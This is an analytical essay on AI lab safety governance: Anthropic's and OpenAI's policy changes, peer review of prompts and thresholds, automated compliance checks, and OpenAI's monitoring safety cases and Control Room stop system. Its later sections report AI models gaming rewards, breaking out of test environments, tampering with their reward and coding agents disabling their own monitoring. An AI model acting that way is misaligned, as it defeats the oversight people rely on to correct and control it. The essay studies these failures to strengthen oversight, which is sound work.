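According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund thought the policy change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker pledge without the new reporting that came with it. But they had not expected Anthropic to pause in any case, and on balance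 they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that the change did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections. The delay in the first case lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other situations, but it has not promised to. The commitment therefore doesn't cover a close race with rivals that lack strong protections, which is when people are most tempted to skip safety work.

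### OpenAI's halt rule and Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework also included a pause. If a model reached the Critical level, the highest danger rating, the company said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements and let other work continue, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the framework dated from 2023, and models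 were now approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. The announcement linked to the 2025 framework, which suggests that the new one was not ready. If so, OpenAI did not update the rules first, although it had expected to. It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke the halt rule. The rule allowed development to continue once the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the requirements OpenAI introduced during Astra's development may have met that test. In early August, OpenAI also had only a preliminary assessment of the model. To check compliance, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI settled on the safeguards and what work it did on Astra before then.

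There is little sign that a release date decided the matter. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's new urgency about safeguards to Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack.

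It is less certain who inside OpenAI was applying the rules. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### When a new rule is an override

A company that loosens a safety rule has overridden it, even if the board approved the change. Whether the change was justified depends on whether the company learned something about the danger or only found the rule hard to follow.

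Anthropic's change to its testing interval is the best example of a company learning from experience. Its original policy required a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, saying the delay had allowed for better tests. That October it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A model can improve a good deal in six months, and relaxing a deadline just after missing it could reasonably raise questions. But Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline and based its case for the change on the quality of the tests.

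The ASL-3 revision is harder to justify as a response to new knowledge. Anthropic's arguments about who is likely to steal a model may be sound, but the company cited no new evidence for them and could have made them months earlier, when no launch depended on the decision.

Anthropic removed the pause pledge for a mixture of reasons. It had learned that its thresholds were more ambiguous in testing than it expected, and that keeping the promise would put it at a serious disadvantage while competitors made no such promise. In the new policy it undertakes to avoid lowering its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That is a good standard, and the company could argue that it met it, because it believes that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But a company under competitive pressure would find that belief convenient, so outsiders have reason to ask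 for stronger evidence than if Anthropic had tightened a rule.

Approval by senior people gives only partial protection. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and release plans are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so the check depends on directors being willing to reject them.

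A waiting period would make these cases easier to judge. A company could apply a tightened rule at once but a loosened one only to models released at least 90 days after the change. Anthropic would then have had to hold Opus 4 to the old ASL-3 security standard. If it already met that standard, the wait would have made little difference. If it did not, Anthropic would have had to delay the model, release it under a lower safety level and defend that choice, or ask the board for a public exception. The waiting period would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for three months, which is a real drawback when the rule blocks useful work, but it would remove the main reason to rewrite a rule in the last week before a launch.

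## Peer review of safety-relevant changes

A waiting period can slow down a company that wants to loosen a written rule, but engineers change prompts and thresholds every week, too often to wait 90 days each time. Peer review is the usual safeguard for these smaller changes, but it works only if the reviewer notices problems the author missed or objects to ones the author chose to ignore. Reviewers are less likely to do either when they are under the same deadline as the author.

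### How software enforces a review

The organisation first lists the files and settings that need review. For an AI service, the list would include system prompts, classifier thresholds, tool permissions, firewall rules, and the code and alert settings of monitors. It should also include the list itself, because otherwise an engineer could remove a setting from the list and then change it without review.

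The organisation then decides who may approve each kind of change. Regulators often require segregation of duties. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, explains this as approval by someone other than the author, so that no individual controls the whole process. If an AI agent writes a change at an engineer's request, the engineer should count as the author, because if the engineer also approves it, the records show two names but only one person has looked at the change.

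Review software can refuse a change that lacks the required approval. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how a tool called Gerrit does this. After an author uploads a proposed change, reviewers comment on it and give it a positive or negative score. Verifiers, who may be people or programs, run tests and score the results. Gerrit merges the change into the official version only when it has the scores the team requires, such as one positive score from a reviewer and one from a verifier.

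A review process can be bypassed, as xAI's was in May 2025. Review offers no protection if engineers can also edit the setting directly on the live service. The service should therefore load its safety-relevant settings only from the reviewed files, and very few people should have the access to change them any other way.

Some people need a way around the barrier, for instance when a service fails at night and no reviewer is awake. The system can let them bypass it and record who made the change, what they changed and why, in a log that they cannot edit. It should also alert someone outside their team immediately, so that a reviewer can approve or reverse the change the next morning. A manager can compare the dates of the bypasses with launch dates, as with exceptions to the release criteria.

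### Why prompts and thresholds escape the rules for code

Most companies wrote their review rules for programmers, but people can change many safety-relevant settings without writing code. An account owner may set a classifier's threshold on a web page. A product manager may write the system prompt in ordinary prose and not think it needs review. Companies deliberately keep these settings outside the code so that staff can change them quickly, as OpenAI's staff did when ChatGPT became sycophantic.

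Changes that begin as experiments can also bypass the review rules. McIntosh and colleagues examined the parts of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, that had the most defects after release. Nine of these parts belonged to one subsystem, and reviewers had seen at most a tenth of the changes to any of the nine. Developers had written much of the subsystem in an "incubation" area with lax review before it became part of the product. Similarly, a trial prompt that performs well in a demonstration can reach users without thorough review.

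Even if a company requires review for these settings, a reviewer may learn very little from the change itself. Review tools show the old and new text side by side. This works fairly well for code, since a programmer can often work out what a new line will do, but nobody can tell from the old and new numbers how many dangerous sessions a classifier will miss. The table gives some invented examples.

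| What the review tool displays | What the reviewer needs as well |
|---|---|
| A threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.75 | Wrong blocks and misses on the same test set at the original, current and proposed values |
| Someone deletes a sentence from the system prompt | The model's answers to a fixed set of dangerous requests, with and without the sentence |
| A firewall rule opens one path | Everything the agent's machine can now reach, and the date the path closes |
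| Someone mutes an alert for two weeks | How many genuine alarms it raised recently, and who will watch in the meantime |

In the running example, a reviewer who saw only the two thresholds and the rise in overall accuracy would have no reason to hesitate.

### The mathematics of a second pair of eyes

Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of missing a hazard in her own change, and the reviewer has the same chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, meaning that her missing the hazard makes him no more likely to miss it, the chance that both miss it is 10% × 10% = 1%, so the review reduces the risk of missing the hazard by 90%.

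Two people who work together are rarely independent. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), the source of the THERP method, sets out five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five:

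probability that the reviewer misses it, given that the author did = d + (1 − d) × k

Here *k* is the reviewer's probability of missing the hazard when working independently, and *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. At THERP's "high" level, *d* is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + k)/2. The table uses a probability of 0.1 for both people.

| Level of dependence | d | Reviewer misses it, given that the author did | Both miss it |
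|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Under high dependence, the review removes less than half of the risk, and a better reviewer hardly helps. An expert who misses only one hazard in 100 when working independently would still miss (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505 of those the author had missed, so the probability that both miss a hazard would fall only from 0.055 to 0.0505. Adding reviewers is also a poor substitute for independence. If each new reviewer is highly dependent on the one before, a company needs four of them to do slightly better than one independent reviewer (0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.009).

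The levels are much less certain than the arithmetic. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of *d* and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure them, using students who operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. They estimated dependence between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. One of the 100% estimates rests on a single student who failed both steps. Every pair they list had at least one student who failed both, which would push the estimates up. Each student was also carrying out a sequence of steps rather than checking a colleague's work.

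So 0.055 is an illustration, not a prediction about any real review. The experiment does suggest that dependence can be strong. The dependence was weaker when the two actions used different areas of the display, which slightly supports the idea that a reviewer should look at different evidence than the author did.

### How a shared deadline creates dependence

A deadline can cause an author and a reviewer to miss the same hazard, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose a team has four ordinary weeks followed by a launch week, with the same number of changes in each. In an ordinary week, the author and reviewer each miss a hazard with probability 0.05. In the launch week, both are tired and short of time, and the probability rises to 0.30 for each. Averaged over the five weeks, each misses one hazard in ten.

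In an ordinary week, both reviewers miss a hazard with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and in the launch week with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The average is 0.02, twice what the company would calculate if it assumed the reviewers' misses were independent. Nine-tenths of these double misses happen in the launch week, so a company that measured its reviewers only in ordinary weeks would think review worked far better than it does.

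Communication between the two adds to the problem, because the reviewer usually reads the author's explanation first. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that authors annotated their changes for the reviewers in about 15% of the reviews studied, and that these reviews turned up barely any defects. Perhaps the authors found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or perhaps the notes led reviewers to check only what the author had already checked. A company can help authors catch their own mistakes without much risk of narrowing the review by having the author write down her reasons, but showing them to the reviewer only after he has examined the test results and recorded his own view.

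Like HEART and SPAR-H, this arithmetic covers only hazards that people overlook. If the engineer knows what a looser threshold will let through and still wants the change, a reviewer on the same launch team has the same reason to accept it. The reviewer should be someone who is responsible for missed dangerous sessions and whose manager is not waiting for the launch.

### What studies of code review have found

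Ordinary code review focuses less on finding faults than most people assume. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports from experience at Microsoft that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. An earlier paper, Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, drew on interviews and surveys of Microsoft developers and classified hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main reason developers gave for reviewing, but the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected.

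The title of the 2015 paper claims more than its evidence supports. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments that are about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. Reviewers who identify 15 real defects in 100 comments did very well if the code had 16 defects, but badly if it had 150.

McIntosh and colleagues tried to measure the benefit more directly by testing whether better-reviewed parts of a program had fewer defects after release. They examined four releases of three open-source projects, controlling for factors such as each part's size and earlier defects. The share of changes that had been reviewed helped to explain defects in two of the four releases. The quality of the reviews seemed to matter too. Among parts where every change had been reviewed, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects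 in all three releases that had enough data. Changes that only their own author had approved predicted defects in one release, and so did changes approved at more than 200 lines an hour. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), added reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to quality.

The raw counts in the 2014 study are a reason for some caution. In Qt 5.0, 18% of the fully reviewed parts had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others. In Qt 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%. Yet review coverage was statistically significant in the model for Qt 5.0 and not in the model for Qt 5.1, where the raw difference is much larger. The result evidently depends a good deal on which other variables are in the model.

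Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) confirmed this suspicion in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* They reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well as models with them, and the apparent effect of review depended on which of the overlapping measures the analyst chose. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, which may be why they seemed to predict new ones. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the findings with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures.

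This is a failure to measure a benefit, not evidence that review has none. Developers had reviewed more than 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0, so there was little unreviewed work to compare with. Some results are more favourable. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), for example, cites a study by Thompson and Wagner in which projects with more review had fewer security issues. But all of these studies counted accidental defects in software. None measured how often a reviewer stops a colleague from knowingly weakening a safeguard, or how often an engineer decides against weakening one because she would have to justify it.

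Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers found only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before. The figure rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third time and reached the project's usual level by the fourth. But the most independent reviewer often doesn't know the system. A company can get reviewers who are both independent and familiar with the system if it appoints a few people from outside the launch team and sends them every change to the safety-relevant settings. Based on these figures, they would know the settings well enough after three or four reviews.

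### Approval by outside boards

Large organisations have often also required a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve each change. DORA's surveys linked approval by people outside the team to slower delivery, and found no evidence linking it to fewer failed changes. The book *Accelerate*, which came out of the same research, calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

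That verdict is too strong for survey data. Respondents described their own organisations, and those who resent a board may judge its results harshly. Companies also don't adopt boards at random. A bank with fragile old systems is more likely to have one than a young company whose software is easy to repair. If the two report the same failure rate, the board may have helped the bank a good deal.

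The measure of failure is an even bigger problem for AI safeguards. DORA's change fail rate counts changes that go wrong in the live system and need fixing. The looser threshold in the running example would cause no outage and would reduce complaints, so it would count as a successful change.

DORA's finding is still a good reason not to send every threshold edit to a committee that meets every two weeks and reads a one-page summary. Staff under a deadline would look for a way around it. But the finding is little evidence for or against using a named reviewer from outside the launch team who usually answers within a day. Czerwonka and colleagues report that the median time to get all the necessary approvals at Microsoft was about 24 hours. The engineer in the running example has two days, so she could get a proper review before the launch if she has the test results ready when she asks for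 it.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

AI tools are also putting pressure on review, because people can now produce changes much faster than their colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The officer measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are packages of changes submitted for review. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

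The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
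| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. The company had set a target for output but none for review, and nobody seems to have decided at the outset that this increase was acceptable.

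He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. AI reviewers may have adequately replaced people for routine work. But a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

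Open-source projects show a milder version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once. People reviewed only about half of that group's changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents cannot explain the whole difference. These are public repositories, and companies may guard their internal safety settings more carefully.

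He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a person's approval. Changes to safety-relevant settings are good candidates for always requiring that approval. They make up a small share of all changes, so people can read them closely even if software reviews nearly everything else.

### A required step under pressure: the surgical checklist

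The rise of silent approvals suggests that a company could require review of every change and still have reviewers approve changes without examining them. Medicine has tested a similar requirement on a large scale with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which makes an operating team stop and confirm certain points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. Like peer review, the checklist is a short compulsory step for skilled people who are usually in a hurry.

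In the first large study, published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*.

Ontario then required its hospitals to use a checklist, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results before and after. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered about 109,000 patients before the change and 106,000 after it. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. With that many patients, a drop of a third would have been very hard to miss.

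Other hospitals' results vary widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% while overall deaths hardly changed. In a British study of orthopaedic operations, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation for the difference is that the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Hospitals in a trial have usually chosen to take part and get help with training, whereas hospitals under a mandate may only need to report compliance. The cardiac study seems to support this, since checklist use was associated with 62% lower mortality, but some of that difference probably reflects the patients rather than the checklist. Surgeons are most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the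 patient is also most likely to die.

The early result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so their result would have included the effect of anything else that improved care in the same months, such as staff taking extra care because they knew researchers were watching. Hospitals with high complication rates also had more room to improve than those in a wealthy province. The published figures cannot separate these explanations, and several may be true.

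The Ontario result is more relevant to AI companies because a rule that every change needs approval is a mandate, not a trial with enthusiastic volunteers. A log with an approval beside every change would look the same whether reviewers had studied the evidence or approved the change without reading it.

A company could find out which by planting faulty changes in its review queue. It might send reviewers 40 similar requests, each containing a known hazard such as a threshold that raises overall accuracy while tripling the misses, and make sure that none can reach the live service. Half would carry a reassuring explanation from the author and a launch date two days away, and the other half would carry only the test results. If reviewers wrongly approved 11 of the 20 requests with the explanation and launch date, and 2 of the other 20, rearranging the THERP formula would give a degree of dependence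 of (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.5, the handbook's "high" level. The company would then need to change who reviews and what they see first, since another signature from the same team would achieve little.

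## Automated compliance checks

A company can plant faults to test whether reviewers read the evidence. It can also have software examine the evidence before a reviewer sees the change. An automated compliance check applies the same standard the night before a launch as in a quiet week. However, it can repeat the same mistake every time, and someone in a hurry may be able to edit the check.

### How a rule becomes a test

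Most safety rules begin as sentences that software cannot apply. For example, "The classifier must remain effective" does not specify how to measure effectiveness or how much is enough. To turn the rule into a check, someone has to choose a measure and a limit and write them in a file that a program can read. In the running example, the check might block any change after which the classifier misses more than 100 of the 1,000 requests that experts labelled as dangerous.

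Software can apply such a rule when someone proposes a change, before each run, or while a system is working. Anthropic, for example, automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before engineers merge them. It also has a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

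Blocking matters because a check that only prints a warning leaves the decision with the person in a hurry. If the engineer's threshold fails a blocking check two days before the launch, she has to fix it or ask someone else to change the limit.

Choosing a number also reveals disagreements before a launch is near, when people can settle them more calmly. People who all want an "effective" classifier may disagree about whether 100 misses is too many. The number should be a fixed ceiling, because a rule that allowed 20 more misses than the last approved version would let engineers raise the total from 50 to 150 over five versions.

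### Checking settings and checking behaviour

A program can check whether a setting has the approved value, or it can test whether the protection works. The table gives invented examples of both.

| Safety rule | Check of the setting | Check of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent runs under a monitor | The launch file names an approved monitor | A harmless planted violation sets off an alert |
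| The agent cannot reach the internet | The list of permitted outside addresses is empty | A connection attempted from the agent's machine fails |
| The classifier stops dangerous requests | The threshold is no looser than the approved value | The classifier misses at most 100 of 1,000 labelled requests |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | The system prompt contains the approved safety instructions | The model still refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests |

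Checks of settings take seconds and give a definite answer, so a company can run them on every change. But a protection can fail even when every setting checked is correct. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A check of the firewall alone might well have passed. OpenAI's monitoring system, which tracks what a model does, flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

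Checks of behaviour are slower, and their results can vary because a language model may answer the same request differently. Regression tests, a common kind, check whether old failures have returned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and used automated attackers to look for new ones. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The result is encouraging and the sample is large, but a model could also receive fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder for the monitor to recognise.

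### How many requests the test needs

The size of the test set determines how confident a team can be in the result. On 1,000 labelled requests, the current threshold in the running example would produce about 50 misses (5%), and the proposed one about 150 (15%).

Some of the difference could be luck, because another 1,000 requests would give slightly different counts. The *standard error* measures how much the gap typically varies by chance. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on *n* requests, it is:

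standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 1,000 requests, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/1,000), or about 0.013. The gap of 0.10 is about 7.6 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. With 100 requests, the standard error is about 0.042, so the same gap is only 2.4 standard errors. If the two thresholds were equally good, a gap that large would still appear in about one in 60 tests.

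That formula assumes the team tests each threshold on a separate set of requests. If software tests both on the same set, the comparison is more precise, because a looser threshold on an unchanged classifier misses everything the stricter one missed, plus some others. The gap becomes about 10.5 standard errors with 1,000 requests and 3.3 with 100. This gain in precision is not guaranteed for a retrained classifier or a rewritten prompt, which may correct some old misses while creating new ones.

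A blocking check also needs a limit. For example, it might reject any threshold that misses more than 10% of the test set. The check is less reliable when the test set is small.

| Labelled dangerous requests | Most misses allowed | Chance of blocking the current threshold | Chance of passing the proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 1% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | almost none | less than 1 in 100,000 |

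An engineer with a deadline can retry a failed check, which raises the proposed threshold's one-in-ten chance of passing. If the software draws 100 new requests for each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The engineer might retry in good faith, believing that the first failure was a fluke. The software should therefore record every attempt and combine the results instead of accepting the first pass.

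Detecting rare failures requires much larger test sets. If a model refuses all 100 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would pass about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 requests without a failure. Few teams will have that many labelled examples of the most dangerous requests, so a pass on those requests is fairly weak evidence.

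### What test sets leave out

Even a large test set covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before its release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

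Some failures appear only when a large and varied public uses a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having AI models search real conversations for these failures, using users' responses as clues. A team could add the failures it finds to the next version of its test set. This method would work better for wrong answers that annoy users than for dangerous answers that users wanted, because users have no reason to complain about the latter.

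The mix of requests also matters. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests concern biological weapons, the classifier could miss all 20 and still stay well below the limit of 100 misses. A separate limit for each kind of danger would prevent this, but 20 requests are too few to measure a change reliably, since the difference between a 5% and a 15% miss rate is about one standard error. The company would have to collect extra examples of the worst dangers, beyond their share of ordinary traffic.

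The test should also include harmless requests. A classifier that blocked everything would miss no dangerous requests, so it would pass a check that counted only misses. If the check also limited how many harmless requests could be blocked, the engineer in the running example could use it to show that the current threshold also has a problem.

If engineers adjust a classifier until it passes the same 1,000 test requests, passing no longer shows much about how it handles other requests. One remedy is to keep a second test set hidden from them and use it only for the final decision. Both sets need new requests regularly because some users look for gaps in the classifier.

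### Anthropic's freeze and re-certification

Anthropic's review of its training tasks is an example of large-scale automated checking in which people could not keep up with the results. Anthropic has been developing tools to detect when training teaches a model bad behavior since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward gaming went undetected until late in training. It started with a few classifiers and eventually reviewed every task automatically, before and during training.

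A person still had to decide what to do about each flagged task, and the system fell behind as staff produced tasks faster in spring 2026. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

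A freeze like Anthropic's, which began in April and lasted about a month, helps but is not enough. Suppose new tasks produce 100 flags a week and reviewers can settle 80. After ten weeks, 200 flags are waiting. Reviewers can clear that backlog during a four-week freeze, when they have time to settle 320 flags. But once the freeze ends, the backlog will grow by 20 a week again unless the company has reduced the number of faulty tasks or made the flags quicker to settle.

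Anthropic also used the month to overhaul the software behind the tasks, introduce an agreed specification that all tasks and rewards had to follow, and add technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. A shared specification makes automated checks easier to write, because software can only test whether a task is sound after people have agreed on what that means. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each task tested and repaired it so that it could be re-certified.

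During the freeze, Anthropic flagged tasks that made up more than 10% of its production mix, and they went back into the mix only after someone had fixed them. Because these tasks were already in production, the earlier review must have passed them, failed to reach them, or missed a later change.

The new process also never flagged some flawed tasks, in addition to those whose flags reviewers wrongly dismissed. Anthropic expects to work more closely with task owners to make the flags more accurate. This is sensible because owners know their tasks best, but they also want their tasks back in training, so they shouldn't be the ones who dismiss the flags.

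To test how faulty tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree.

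Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more serious incidents. The experiment makes that plausible, but it used a high concentration of faulty tasks, so it cannot show how much harm a normal training mix would do if a tenth of the tasks were faulty. Anthropic also attributes the backlog to how fast it was producing tasks and does not mention a launch date, so the case is evidence more about volume than about deadlines.

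### OpenAI's safety-case requirement

AI coding agents at OpenAI had themselves switched off monitoring, and in October 2026 the company announced stricter checks in response. According to its report, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) quotes at length, OpenAI had updated Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that it requires for all internal use of Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also planned to require a safety case on monitoring for every category of *workload*, meaning a job that runs on its computers, and to automatically stop any workload that fell short.

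The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI responded by giving it specific instructions about monitoring. The general rule had evidently left too much room for interpretation, as does a rule that a classifier must remain "effective".

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The company also doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

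By November, OpenAI had software to enforce part of the plan. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case and receives an identification number.
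2. The job attaches this number to every request it sends to a model.
3. Before the model answers, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, the software refuses the request. The researcher's code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Control Room is also designed to *fail closed*, so models stop answering if it breaks down. If it failed open, every job would continue unchecked during a breakdown, and someone in a hurry would gain by causing one. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at launch this protection covered only research on the most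 advanced models, with the rest due to follow within days.

Control Room can confirm that a job names an approved safety case, but a person still has to judge whether the argument is sound. The job may also not match its case. A researcher could change a job after approval, or name a case written for less risky work, and the case number would still be valid. The mismatch would go unnoticed unless someone compared the two. A software check for a document can therefore become the kind of box-ticking that may have weakened surgical checklists in Ontario.

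Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores permissions instead of looking each one up every time. OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero, but deciding to stop a job takes much longer. Under monitoring rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to investigate the most serious alerts, so about an hour could pass before the 35-second delay begins.

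OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or disclosed how often the system stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Frequent false alarms would give researchers a reason to look for a way around the system.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model to produce output). If a company monitored half of its inference at that rate, its total inference computing would rise by about 10%. The percentage varies widely between kinds of work.

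OpenAI limits the cost of monitoring by doing it in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or piece of a word the model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful and more expensive AI investigators.

For a team near a deadline, even a 20% overhead is a strong incentive to switch monitoring off. A job that consists entirely of inference and would take ten days on the team's machines takes about 12 days if monitoring shares those machines. A company can remove much of this incentive by giving monitoring its own computers and budget, so that a team saves no time by dropping it.

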